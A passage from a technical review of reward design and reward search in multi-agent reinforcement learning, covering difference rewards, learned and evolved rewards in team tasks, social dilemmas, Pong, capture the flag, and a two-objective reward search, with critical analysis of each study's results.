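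Mannion and colleagues compared rewards on a task in which 50 or 100 tourists spread out over five sections of a beach. The task has two conflicting objectives, one based on crowding and the other on the mix of two types of tourist. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if neither objective can be improved without worsening the other. Across 50 runs, agents trained with difference rewards found all 12 Pareto-optimal outcomes in the 50-tourist version and 16 of 19 in the 100-tourist version. Agents trained with the team reward or a purely local reward found none in either version. With potential-based shaping added to the team reward, agents in the 50-tourist version found 10 when the potential contained a good hint (attract everyone to the middle section to relieve the others) and 1 when it contained a poor one. In the 100-tourist version, they found none with either hint.

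The more recent *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tests individual rewards for eight agents fighting a simulated fire. After each step, the simulator replays the step without one agent's suppression, using the same random events, and bases that agent's reward on how much more would have burned. With the same learning algorithm, these rewards lowered the burn score from 26.6% under the shared reward to 20.9%. In all eight same-seed comparisons, they beat both the shared reward and a local reward for treating cells on or next to the fire. The local reward is also individual, so giving each agent its own reward isn't enough by itself. A neural network that learned to estimate each agent's credit did no better than the shared reward.

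The expert has to know what the team would have scored in a situation that never happened. This requires either a formula for G or a simulator that can return to any moment and run an extra simulation for each agent. Where an agent can't simply be removed, the expert substitutes a default action, and *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that this choice can cause problems. In tasks that need several agents at once, such as the object-transport experiment in a later section, an agent that arrives first may earn nothing because removing it doesn't change the team's score. Difference rewards also don't make a sparse reward denser. If G is zero until the team succeeds, D_i is usually zero until then too, so shaping or search could still help.

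### A reward-learner inside each agent

Liu and colleagues extended the optimal reward problem to teams. In the notation used earlier, the aim is to find

(R₁*, …, R_n*) = arg max 𝔼[ f(h) ], where h ∼ ⟨A₁(R₁), …, A_n(R_n), M⟩

The maximum is over sets of reward functions, one for each agent, and f(h) is the team reward per time step, averaged over the agents' lifetime. As with a single agent, the best set depends on the agents' limits, which now include not knowing what the other agents are about to do.

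Each agent in the experiments has a planner and a reward-learner. The planner simulates many possible futures from the current state, up to a fixed number of steps ahead, and chooses the action with the highest estimated total reward. It has a perfect model of the environment but not of its teammate, so it counts how often the teammate has taken each action and samples the teammate's simulated actions from those frequencies. The reward-learner is the gradient method of Sorg and colleagues, with the team reward as its objective.

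The search space was tiny. Agent i's reward was

R_i = team reward + θ_i × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent was last in its current place. A positive θ_i favours places the agent hasn't visited recently, and a negative one favours staying put. Both coefficients start at zero, so the agents begin with the plain team reward. Liu and colleagues compared three teams: one that kept the team reward, one in which each agent learned its own θ, and one in which both agents had to share a single learned θ.

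The experiments used two tasks. In Food-Shelter, food appears at the end of one of five corridors, and the team gains 1 point when an agent gathers it. A shelter at the other end of the grid breaks with probability 0.3 at each step, and the team loses 1 point per step until an agent repairs it. Ideally, one agent fetches food while the other stays at the shelter. In Pursuit, two agents earn 1 point by trapping a fleeing prey in a corner of a 5-by-5 grid, and neither needs a special role.

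The experimenters varied the planning depth from 2 to 8 steps and the number of simulated futures from 50 to 500, ran each team 100 times, and measured the computing time per decision. Scores were low in every setting, with charts running from −0.02 to 0.1 points per step for Food-Shelter and from 0 to 0.12 for Pursuit. For every amount of computing time, both teams with learned rewards beat the one that kept the plain team reward. In Food-Shelter, separate rewards did best, a shared learned reward did slightly worse, and the plain team reward did far worse. In Pursuit, the shared learned reward did best and separate rewards came second, because there were no roles to fill and the second coefficient only made the search harder.

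In Food-Shelter, one agent usually learned a slightly positive coefficient θ and became the food gatherer, while the other learned a slightly negative one and stayed near the shelter. *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, an earlier conference version of the work by Liu, Singh and colleagues, shows that runs scored worse when the two coefficients did not separate. So the agents could learn useful rewards despite non-stationarity, but some runs ended with a poor division of roles.

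The researchers then added a "stay" action, which is useful at the shelter but wastes the food gatherer's time. The action also gives the planner more possibilities to consider. With the plain team reward, the food gatherer stayed 1,113 times under one planner setting and 683 times under another. With a learned reward, it stayed 185 and 140 times.

The results also depended on how the agents predicted each other's actions. Liu and colleagues tried seven prediction methods, which differed in what the predicted action could depend on. Learned rewards beat the team reward with all seven. But when the predictions in Food-Shelter depended on the positions of both agents and the food, both coefficients stayed negative on average, and neither agent became a proper explorer.

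### When does finding a better reward pay for itself?

Liu and colleagues distinguish two claims about learned rewards, using terms from earlier work on single agents. Weak mitigation means that the search space contains a reward that guides a limited agent to better results than the given reward does, without counting the resources needed to find it. Strong mitigation means that the agent does better even when the search uses some of the agent's own resources.

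The experiments tested strong mitigation by counting the time spent learning a reward toward the time limit for each decision. With a limit of 0.8 seconds, for example, one team could spend all of it planning, while the other had to spend part of it learning a reward. The team that learned a reward scored higher in both tasks and at every time limit tested.

This is a stronger result than showing that a good reward exists, but the search needed unusually little computation, with one coefficient per agent and a gradient that comes from the planner itself. An outer loop that trains a new team for every candidate would need much more. The advantage also depends on the agents' limits. At the greatest planning depth, agents with the plain team reward specialised at least as well as those with learned rewards. All the results are for two agents. Liu and colleagues point out that each agent's share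 of the computation doesn't grow with team size, but whether larger teams would learn as stably is an open question.

The baseline in these experiments was the given team reward, not one designed by an expert. A designer who knew Food-Shelter could have rewarded one agent for food and the other for repairs, or used difference rewards. The experiments therefore show that a search can improve on the obvious default for a team, but they don't compare the result with an expert's reward. The search also drew on some expertise, since people chose the recency feature because it had worked for single agents.

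### Inferring a dense reward from rankings

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, compare a learned reward with a hand-designed shaping reward. Their method is for tasks where the original reward is correct but arrives too rarely. It alternates between two phases:

1. The agents train on the current learned reward, and the system stores short segments of what they saw and did.
2. The system draws pairs of segments and checks which one earned more of the original reward. It then adjusts a neural network, the learned reward function, so that the better segment also gets the higher total from the network.

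If the network gives two segments totals of a and b, it implicitly predicts that the first is better with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). Training raises the probability of the correct answer. The network gives a reward for every step, so the agents get frequent feedback even when the original reward is sparse. The method needs only one training run, so it takes much less computation than an outer loop that starts fresh agents for each candidate reward. But it only trains the learned reward to agree with the original one about which segments are better, and doesn't test whether the learned reward leads to higher fitness.

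A theorem justifies this for a single agent in a deterministic environment. If two reward functions rank all possible trajectories in the same order, they have the same optimal policies. With several agents, the same moves can be good or bad depending on whether a teammate blocks the corridor, so an agent has no single optimal policy and no fixed ranking of its trajectories. Abboud and Gal therefore reason about best responses. They hold every other agent's policy fixed, so the remaining agent faces a single-agent problem and the theorem applies. If the two rewards rank each agent's trajectories in the same order whatever the other agents' policies are, all best responses stay the same, and so do the Nash equilibria.

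The assumption of determinism matters because keeping returns in the same order doesn't always keep their averages in the same order. Suppose one action always returns 5 and another returns 0 or 12 with equal chances. The second is better on average, 6 against 5. Taking square roots keeps the order of the three returns, but the second action now averages about 1.73, which is worse than the first action's 2.24. Teammates that explore at random make each agent's environment random in this way. In practice, the network also learns from a limited sample of segments while all policies keep changing. The theorem therefore motivates the design but doesn't guarantee that the trained team keeps its original equilibria. Even an exact guarantee wouldn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Mannion and colleagues note that a badly chosen potential can lead a team to a worse equilibrium, even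 though it also preserves the equilibria.

The experiments used 8, 16 or 32 agents that have to reach one goal after another on a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles. Each agent sees its surroundings and a planned route, and earns 0.01 for each point on the route that it reaches. To make this reward sparse, the experimenters saved it up and paid it out every 10, 20 or 30 steps. Each agent was paid for its own progress, so the method had to deal with delay but did not have to divide a team reward. All agents shared one policy network and one reward network. The hand-designed baseline was potential-based shaping with the Manhattan distance to the goal (horizontal plus vertical distance, ignoring walls). These are the average totals of the original reward at the end of training over ten seeds, for agents trained with independent PPO, a policy-gradient method:

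| Agents | Steps between payments | No shaping | Distance-based shaping | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 16 | 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 16 | 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |
| 32 | 20 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

ARMS had no advantage when agents received the original reward at every step. When rewards were delayed, it led by a wide margin, but its agents still almost never reached their goals. The whole team of 16 reached an average of about half a goal per 256-step episode. The agents had learned to move back and forth over a point on the route, collecting a small reward every other step. Because they kept doing this, the reward network's training data contained little else, and it had no examples from which to learn that other behaviour was better.

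Abboud and Gal then raised the exploration setting from 0.023 to 0.35. The team of 16 reached about 8 goals per episode, and the team of 32 reached about 30, or about one per agent. With a second learning algorithm, the team of 8 still reached only about one goal per episode. Abboud and Gal conclude that agents trained with ARMS complete tasks more often than the baseline, but they report the number of goals only for ARMS. Their comparison with distance-based shaping therefore relies on the same route reward that the agents had exploited.

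The high-exploration agents were also tested on 50 new maps. Agents trained with ARMS generally collected the route reward faster and collided less. With 32 agents, there were 4.3 collisions per step with ARMS, compared with 6.6 with distance-based shaping and 7.8 with no shaping. This may reflect better coordination, but agents that spend part of their time moving back and forth in one place would probably also collide less. The hand-designed distance-based shaping was also a modest baseline for a map where obstacles fill 30% of the squares. The agents already had a planned route, and a potential based on its remaining length would have accounted for the obstacles.

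## What should the search maximise when agents' interests conflict?

The teams in the previous section had one shared measure of success, so the outer loop had an obvious target. When each agent has its own measure, a reward function that helps one agent can hurt the others. Suppose two boats fish the same lake, and each can fish lightly or heavily. These are their catches, with boat 1's first:

| | Boat 2 fishes lightly | Boat 2 fishes heavily |
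|---|---|---|
| Boat 1 fishes lightly | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Boat 1 fishes heavily | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each boat learns from the reward

own catch + k × the other boat's catch

and the search chooses k for each boat. If the other boat fishes lightly, fishing lightly pays 3 + 3k and fishing heavily pays 4. If the other boat fishes heavily, the two rewards are 4k and 1 + k. In both cases, fishing lightly pays more when k is above 1/3.

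Both boats start with k = 1 and catch 3 each. If the outer loop scores boat 1's reward function by boat 1's own catch, it lowers boat 1's k to 0, because boat 1 then catches 4. Boat 2 then catches nothing, and the total falls from 6 to 4. The same procedure next lowers boat 2's k, which raises boat 2's catch from 0 to 1. Each change raises the catch of the boat whose reward function changed, yet both boats end up catching 1 instead of 3. If the outer loop scores both reward functions by the total catch, it keeps both values of k above 1/3.

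Situations like this are social dilemmas, in which individual and collective interests conflict. The optimal reward problem includes a fitness function but doesn't specify whose fitness it measures, so the designer has to decide. Even "the group's fitness" can be defined in more than one way. If a heavy-fishing boat caught 7 next to a light-fishing one, the total would be highest when one boat took everything. A designer who objects to that could maximise the smaller of the two catches.

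### Evolved rewards in two social dilemmas

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) compared individual and group selection in two five-player grid games. In both games, an apple is worth 1 point and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

- In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but waste builds up in a separate aquifer and slows their growth, eventually to zero. Someone has to leave the field and clean, which earns nothing.
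- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and never grow back in an area that the players have stripped bare. Each player gains by picking quickly, but the group gains if everyone holds back.

Players can also tag each other. The tagger loses 1 point and the target loses 50, so players can use tags to punish free-riders.

Each agent learned from its own points plus an extra reward from a small neural network, the reward network. The network's inputs were the recent points of all five players, with older points counting for less, and the agent's own total was always the first input. The network had two hidden units and only 14 parameters to evolve.

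The search used population-based training, in which many agents learn at the same time and weaker ones periodically copy stronger ones, with small random changes. This search is Lamarckian, as defined earlier, because the copies inherit trained policies. Wang and colleagues trained 50 policies and drew five of them to play each episode. They varied whether agents had a reward network, whether the players in an episode shared one, and who played with whom. "Matched" below means cooperative agents played with other cooperative agents.

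| Reward network | Co-players | Network selected on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | – | About 0 points for the group in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| None | Matched | – | Same as above |
| One per agent | Random | Individual points | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent | Matched | Individual points | Very high in both |
| One shared by all five | Random | Group points | As high as with matching |

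In Harvest, the group gets 400 points if everyone picks as fast as possible. Individual reward networks did little to change that score when co-players were chosen at random, for the same reason that boat 1's k fell to zero. A network that makes its agent generous lowers that agent's score and raises everyone else's, so selection removes it.

Matching similar agents directs the benefits of generosity to other generous agents. If boats only met boats with the same k, those with k = 1 would catch 3 and those with k = 0 would catch 1, so selection on individual catch would favour k = 1. But matching requires a reliable measure of cooperativeness, and the researchers wrote a different one for each game. In Cleanup they counted the steps an agent spent cleaning, and in Harvest they measured how far its score fell below the group's average.

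The shared network did not need this measure. Policies still spread according to individual points, while reward networks came from a separate population and spread according to the whole group's points. A selfish policy could spread, but its copies kept learning from reward networks selected for helping groups. The pairings also changed each episode, so a reward network had to work with many different policies.

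Unlike the arm with individual networks, this arm used the same network for all five players and based selection on group points. Wang and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the gain came from group fitness alone.

The shared network also matched inequity aversion, a hand-crafted reward from 2018 that penalises an agent for having more or less than the others. People chose the form of that reward, but a grid search set its coefficients, much as evolution set the weights of the network's more flexible formula. People also chose the network's inputs, and including every player's points gave it a strong hint that other players' success might matter.

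The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights ended near zero. Wang and colleagues interpret this network as simply rewarding an agent when others receive points, much like a positive k. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents in this game needed a more complex reward to keep others from over-picking. A designer might not have guessed that the two games needed different social preferences.

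Another version of the network used the points each player expected to receive in future. It usually did worse and was less stable, probably because the agents first had to learn to predict their points. Both versions assume that every agent knows the others' rewards or predictions perfectly.

Recent work has tried group measures other than total points. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) proposes ranking recorded episodes by a measure of "cooperative resilience" and then fitting a reward function to the ranking. It responds to the concern that ordinary rewards often favour short-term individual gains, which can undermine collective welfare, especially when something disrupts the environment. The procedure resembles ARMS in the previous section, but it ranks episodes by a group measure instead of each agent's own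 sparse reward. The designer still decides what counts as good for the group when defining the measure.

All these methods assume that one designer controls every agent's reward. Someone who builds only one of the boats can't give the other a better k, and a generous boat with a selfish neighbour catches nothing. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) addresses this case by studying how an agent that learns only from its own reward can maintain cooperation, resist exploitation, and induce cooperation from a co-player that would otherwise defect.

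### Pong with eight possible rewards

In a contest, one side's win is the other's loss, so the designer has to choose a side or reward something other than winning. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) tried three fitness measures in the video game Pong: points won, points lost, and average rally length, which they called cooperation.

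They divided the screen into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the learner's own paddle. Each reward function assigns every region a reward of 0 or 1, which the learner receives for each step the ball spends there, so there are 2³ = 8 possible functions. For example, the function 100 gives a reward of 1 only while the ball is behind the opponent's paddle.

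The search started with three random reward functions and trained an agent on each with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. After every million training steps, it tested the agents for 100,000 steps, dropped the worst reward function for each fitness measure, and added two untried ones. The remaining reward functions were 100 for winning, 000 for losing and 110 for long rallies.

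Muszyński and colleagues also trained agents on three rewards based on the score, which a designer might have written directly. They tested every agent at eight checkpoints, from two to nine million training steps:

| Fitness measure | Searched reward | Average | At 9 million steps | Score-based reward | Average | At 9 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points won | 100 | 337 | 505 | 1 for each point won | 361 | 482 |
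| Points lost | 000 | 1,342 | 1,374 | 1 for each point lost | 1,382 | 1,382 |
| Steps per rally | 110 | 187 | 223 | 1 while nobody scores | 155 | 156 |

The searched reward was clearly better only for long rallies. For winning, the score-based reward had the higher average but was less steady. At three million steps, its agent mostly kept its paddle in the lower part of the screen and won no points. Muszyński and colleagues suggest that the reward 100 gave steadier results because it is given on more steps. But they report only one score per reward at each checkpoint, with no spread between seeds, so some of these differences may be luck.

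The reward function 000 always gives zero reward, so its agent learned nothing and lost nearly every point. It lost more points than an agent moving at random, which lost 981 on average. This is a valid solution, since the fitness measure only counted lost points, but it isn't evidence that the search found a reward function that teaches an agent to lose.

Which rewards survive also depends on when the search stops. At eight million steps, 110 led to rallies of 253 steps and 010 to rallies of 181. A million steps later, 010 was slightly ahead, by 229 to 223. By then, all the other rewards that made agents lose nearly every point had also overtaken 000.

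Only the right-hand paddle learns in this experiment, so the "cooperation" comes from one agent learning to keep the ball in play, not from two agents learning to help each other. Evolution is also unnecessary with eight candidates, because a designer can try them all. Muszyński and colleagues did this to check their results, and say they kept the space small partly for this reason. The experiment does show how much depends on the choice of fitness, since the same eight candidates in the same game gave a different winner for each measure.

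### Capture the flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) evolves rewards for agents that all learn at once. The agents play capture the flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person video game. Two teams of two each try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. Tagging an opponent sends that player back to base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Teammates share a common interest, which is opposed to the other team's.

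An agent's fitness was its team's probability of winning. A reward given only for winning was too sparse to learn from, because it arrived once, after 4,500 actions. Each agent therefore had its own table of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent, or the other team capturing a flag.

The outer loop was population-based training with 30 agents. It matched agents of similar skill, estimated their strength from the results, and periodically compared pairs. A clearly weaker agent copied the stronger one's policy, reward table and learning settings. Each copied number then had a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%.

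People chose the 13 events and gave each a positive or negative sign, and only the initial sizes were random. Since a change of 20% can't flip a number's sign, the search could adjust the size of each event's reward but not whether it was positive or negative.

The hand-designed baseline used the default points of Quake III:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Capturing the flag | 6 |
| A teammate capturing the flag | 5 |
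| Tagging an opponent who has the flag | 2 |
| Picking up a flag, returning one, or tagging any other opponent | 1 |
| The other seven events | 0 |

The values in this reward come from a scoreboard for human players, although Jaderberg and colleagues call it "hand tuned" in one place. It has no penalties, not even for letting the other team capture a flag.

The best-known result uses Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which larger gaps mean more predictable wins. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) reports a rating of nearly 1,600 for its agents with evolved rewards, called FTW ("For The Win"). Synced (2019), a technology news site, gives 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones. An agent trained against copies of itself, with the Quake points as its reward, peaked below the strong humans, and one rewarded only for winning stayed near the level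 of random play, at about 500.

These ratings don't isolate the effect of the reward. The FTW agent also trained in a population and had a neural network that worked on two timescales, while the baseline had neither. The fair comparison is between two agents that both trained in a population and had the same simpler network, one with Quake points and the other with evolved rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues tested both on "fetch", a version of the game without opponents, using new maps and 10,000 matches:

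| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Quake points, trained against itself | 9 |
| Quake points, trained in a population | 14 |
| Evolved rewards, trained in a population | 23 |
| Evolved rewards, population and two-timescale network (FTW) | 37 |

Evolving the rewards raised the score from 14 to 23, and adding the two-timescale network raised it to 37. The evolved rewards therefore account for less than half of the gap between the simplest baseline and the full agent. Fetch measures how well two teammates collect flags when nobody interferes, which is only part of winning. When the researchers trained the simpler agent on fetch itself, with a hand-written reward of 1 for picking up or capturing a flag, it scored 30, compared with 23 when it was trained on a related task with evolved rewards.

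### Moving targets

In the capture-the-flag search, a reward table's fitness depended on the 29 other agents, which were changing too. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the formula for the optimal reward assumes that only one agent is learning. If the others learn too, the environment is non-stationary, so the fitness of a behaviour and the best reward both change. They conclude that there is "no clear fixed point" for the evolution of rewards to reach.

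In a game with two gates, an attacker chooses one to attack and a defender chooses one to guard. Each candidate reward makes an agent prefer either the left or the right gate. If the attacker's reward favours left, the defender's best reward favours left too. The attacker then does better with a reward that favours right, so the defender's best reward also changes to right. That makes left the better choice for the attacker again. No pair of these rewards is best for both sides at once, so the search keeps cycling through the same rewards. A larger set of candidates might include rewards that make agents choose at random, and a pair of those could be stable.

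Co-evolution doesn't always have this effect. In the fishing example, selection on individual catch settles at a fixed point where both boats have k = 0, which is a bad outcome.

The evolved rewards in capture the flag did keep changing. Early in training, agents gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for an opposing capture doubled. At about the same time, agents defended their home base more often. The experiment doesn't show whether the rewards changed because opponents became stronger or because a single learner needs different rewards at different stages, first to learn to take the flag and then to learn everything else.

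The search produced a sequence of rewards, each suited to the opponents at the time and, as in any Lamarckian search, to partly trained agents. A designer who wants a reusable reward function would have to test the final reward table on new agents.

Progress is also hard to measure when opponents keep changing, because an agent can keep winning half its games whether all the agents are improving or just cycling through the same strategies. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore included players that didn't change, such as scripted bots, and fixed one bot's rating at 1,000. They also looked for weaknesses that the population had not exposed by having two professional game testers play against a pair of FTW agents on one complex map. After six hours, the testers could win consistently because they had learned to avoid the agents' preferred routes. When the map changed every game, they won only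 25% of the time.

Abrantes and colleagues give agents a fixed reward instead of searching for one. The reward is based on the survival and reproduction of an agent's genes, so the agent also benefits from its relatives' success, in proportion to how closely they are related. In the fishing example, siblings share half their genes on average, so k would be 1/2 and they would fish lightly. First cousins share an eighth, which is below the threshold of 1/3, so they would fish heavily. In two simple simulated environments, agents trained this way survived and reproduced better than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. The reward stays in line with fitness as the population changes, but Abrantes and colleagues don't claim it is the best one to learn from.

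## How is final performance traded against the effort of learning?

Many of the searches so far gave each candidate reward function a single fitness score. If that score measures only final behaviour, it leaves out how long the agents took to learn it. The two reward functions for the grid task in the first section had the same optimal policy, but agents learned it much sooner with one than with the other. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) start from the same observation in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* and study how the choice of reward affects learning speed.

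If two reward functions lead to equally good behaviour, the one that does so with less training is clearly better. The choice is harder when the faster one leads to slightly worse behaviour. A warehouse that trains its robots once and uses them for years can accept slow learning, but one that retrains them every morning for a new floor plan may prefer faster learning, even if the robots perform slightly worse.

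*A Flexible Approach for Designing Optimal Reward Functions* (Grunitzki, da Silva and Bazzan, 2017) changed the optimal reward problem so that the search measures final performance and learning effort separately.

### The extended optimal reward problem

With slightly changed letters, their version is to find

R* = arg max over R ∈ 𝓡(J) of 𝔼[ F(H) ], where H ∼ ⟨I(R), M⟩

- I(R) is a group of agents that all learn from the same reward function R. The group can have one member, so the formula covers single agents too.
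- M is the environment, as before, and H is the set of histories that the agents produce in it.
- J is a list of features. A feature here is a situation in which an agent might receive a reward, such as hitting a wall.
- 𝓡(J) is the set of all reward functions that the search can build from that list.
- F(H) is a pair of numbers, [f₁(H), f₂(H)]. The fitness f₁ measures the quality of the final behaviour, and f₂ measures the learning effort, for example the time until the agents stop improving. The designer defines both.

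The formula is written as a maximisation, but a designer wants effort to be low. In the experiment below, fitness is a number of steps, which should also be low, so the search minimises both fitness and effort.

Each reward function has the form

R = s₁w₁P₁ + s₂w₂P₂ + … + sₙwₙPₙ

The environment determines s_k, which is 1 when situation k occurs and 0 when it doesn't. The search sets the weight w_k, a number between −1 and 1 that gives the size of the reward, and the switch P_k, which is 1 to include the feature or 0 to leave it out. For a robot with the features "reached the dock" and "hit a wall", weights of 0.9 and −0.4 with switches of 1 and 0 give a reward of 0.9 for docking and nothing for a collision. With n features, the search sets 2n variables.

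The switches let the search remove a feature completely. A weight of zero would have the same effect, but a search over real numbers almost never lands on exactly zero, so without switches every feature would keep at least a small weight. The designer can also see from the result which features the reward function can do without. Grunitzki and colleagues present this as an improvement on earlier methods, in which the designer had to decide beforehand which situations could earn a reward. A person still has to write the list of features, but can include doubtful ones and let the search remove them.

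Because all agents share one reward function, the number of variables doesn't depend on how many agents there are. Ten features give 20 variables whether the team has two agents or 200, whereas separate reward functions for 200 agents would need 4,000. But a shared function lacks the advantage that Liu and colleagues found in Food-Shelter, where separate rewards helped two agents settle into different roles.

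### Comparing candidates on two scores

A single fitness score puts all candidates in order from best to worst. Two scores may not. These three candidates are invented, and lower numbers are better in both columns:

| Invented candidate | Steps to finish the task after training | Learning effort |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 40 |
| B | 14 | 25 |
| C | 15 | 30 |

B is better than C on both measures, so B "dominates" C, and someone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose C. A leads to better behaviour but B takes less effort, so neither dominates the other. Both are therefore Pareto-optimal. Together they form what *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the Pareto front, the set of all solutions that no other solution dominates.

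The answer to the extended problem is therefore usually a set of reward functions, from which a person picks one. Any optimiser that can handle two objectives and a mixture of real and whole numbers could search for this set. Grunitzki and colleagues chose a two-objective version of CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts the shape of its sampling distribution. Ordinary CMA-ES uses a ranking of candidates to choose where to sample next. The two-objective version ranks them by dominance. Candidates that no other candidate dominates rank first, then those that only the first group dominates, and so on. Among candidates of equal rank, it favours those that add most to the range of trade-offs.

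### Two agents carrying one object

The test task comes from a survey chapter, Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter (2010), *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two agents on a 7-by-6 grid with obstacles have to carry an object to a home base. An agent that reaches the cell directly to the left or right of the object grasps it automatically and can't let go. The object moves only when the agents hold it from both sides and pull in the same direction. At each step an agent can move one cell or stand still. If its target cell is occupied, it stays where it is, and if both agents try to enter the same cell, neither moves. The fastest possible delivery takes 12 steps.

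The agents have to coordinate twice. A narrow passage lets only one through at a time, so one has to go first. Later, they have to agree on whether to carry the object to the left or right of an obstacle just below the home base.

Each agent is a separate Q-learner. It observes both agents' positions and whether each is holding the object, which makes 15,876 possible states, and with five actions its table has 79,380 entries. Separate Q-learners can coordinate on this task, which was already quite learnable with the original reward. In 100 runs by Buşoniu and colleagues, they did as well as two algorithms that explicitly take the other agent into account, and all three usually reached good performance within 20 to 30 episodes. The agents came to prefer one of the equally good solutions by chance and then ignored the others.

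That reward gives 10 when the object reaches the base, 1 when an agent has just grasped it, and 0 otherwise. It has no penalty for wasting time, so the agents have a reason to hurry only because the discount factor of 0.98 makes later rewards count for less. Grunitzki and colleagues used this reward as their hand-designed baseline, with all values divided by ten. If the Q-values start at zero, dividing every reward by the same number doesn't change what the agents do.

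For the search, they wrote a list of ten features. Fitness was the number of steps the agents needed in the current episode, and effort was the total number of decisions that all agents took over their lifetimes. Each search stopped after 1,000 evaluations. In 30 repetitions, the method produced 102 Pareto-optimal reward functions, and the researchers selected one for comparison with the baseline:

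| | Hand-designed reward | Searched reward |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to deliver the object | 17.83 ± 1.74 | 12.4 ± 0.72 |
| Learning effort | 37.97 ± 3.03 | 26.83 ± 1.29 |

With the searched reward, agents were 0.4 steps slower than the optimum, compared with 5.83 steps for the baseline. They also needed 29% less effort. These are the two reward functions:

| Situation | Hand-designed | Searched |
|---|---|---|
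| The object is at the home base | 1 | 0.77 |
| The agent grasped the object | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| The agent hit a wall | – | −0.47 |
| The agent tried to move the object alone | – | – |
| The agent tried to enter a cell occupied by an agent | – | −0.08 |
| The agent tried to enter a cell occupied by an object | – | −0.28 |
| The other agent tried to enter the same cell | – | – |
| The agents pulled the object in an uncoordinated way | – | – |
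| The agent stood still | – | −0.59 |
| Anything else | 0 | −0.23 |

The most important difference may be the −0.23 in the last row, which penalizes ordinary moves. Suppose both agents have grasped the object but take a detour and deliver it on step 18 instead of step 12. With the hand-designed reward, this lowers the delivery's value at the start of the episode from 0.80 to 0.71. Such a small difference is hard to detect while an agent still makes many random moves. With the searched reward, six extra moves at −0.23 each lower the return by about 1.1, which is more than the reward for the delivery. Negative rewards also encourage exploration, as in the first section's grid task.

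Grasping the object earns a larger reward (0.86) than delivering it (0.77), although delivery is the goal of the task. A person would probably not have set the rewards this way. The larger reward for grasping makes some sense as guidance, because the grasp comes earlier in the episode and an agent can achieve it without its partner. It does no harm here because an agent can't let go of the object, so it can't collect the grasping reward repeatedly.

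The three features that the search switched off all describe failures to work together. Unless the "anything else" row covers these situations, the agent receives a reward of zero in them, which is better than the −0.23 for an ordinary move. An agent that is holding the object while its partner is still on the way could then avoid the −0.59 for standing still by pulling at the object in vain. It is unknown whether the trained agents did this, but the possibility shows that even a reward function with ten readable rows can contain incentives that are easy to miss.

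### Why this pair shows no trade-off

The searched reward beat the baseline on both measures, as B beats C in the invented example. This shows that the baseline could be improved, but not how much final performance a designer has to give up for faster learning, or the reverse. The differences among the 102 Pareto-optimal reward functions would show that trade-off, but Grunitzki and colleagues give scores for only one of them. The 102 also come from 30 separate repetitions, about 3.4 from each, so a reward function that was Pareto-optimal in one repetition might well lose on both measures to one from another.

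The two measures also overlap. If every lifetime has the same number of episodes, the total number of decisions is the area under the learning curve, which plots steps per episode during training. Fitness is the value of that curve at the end of training. Agents that end up delivering in 12 steps instead of 18 therefore add fewer decisions to their "learning effort" in every episode after they have finished learning.

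This overlap could explain nearly the whole difference in effort. The effort scores can't be counts of single decisions, because two agents make 24 decisions in one perfect episode. Grunitzki and colleagues state neither the unit nor the length of a lifetime. If the unit is 1,000 decisions and a lifetime is 1,000 episodes, agents that performed at their final level from the first episode would have efforts of 35.66 with the baseline and 24.8 with the searched reward. The actual scores are only 2.31 and 2.03 higher. About 10.9 of the 11.1 units saved would then come from faster deliveries after learning, and less than 0.3 from faster learning. Both assumptions are guesses, and a shorter lifetime would change the result. A cleaner measure of speed would count only the decisions made before the agents first reach a fixed standard.

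The difference between the two reward functions is probably not just luck. The gap of 5.43 steps is more than twice the sum of the two spreads in the table, and the gap in effort is more than 2.5 times the sum of its spreads. However, a reward function chosen for having the best of many noisy scores tends to look better than it is, which a later section discusses. The article doesn't explain how the researchers chose this one out of 102.

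The cause of the improvement is harder to identify. The people who ran the search supplied ten features, while the baseline uses only three of them and gives zero reward for one of those. A person with the same list might have added a small penalty for each step and closed much of the gap without a search. The baseline's designers also wrote it for a different purpose, an illustrative example that compares learning algorithms, where a plain reward that every algorithm can learn from is good enough.

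In a two-page extended abstract, Grunitzki and colleagues describe their results as partial and name more agents and more features as the next step. The dblp bibliography lists an eight-page 2018 paper by the same three researchers, *Towards Designing Optimal Reward Functions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Problems*.

### Learning effort, search computation and human labour

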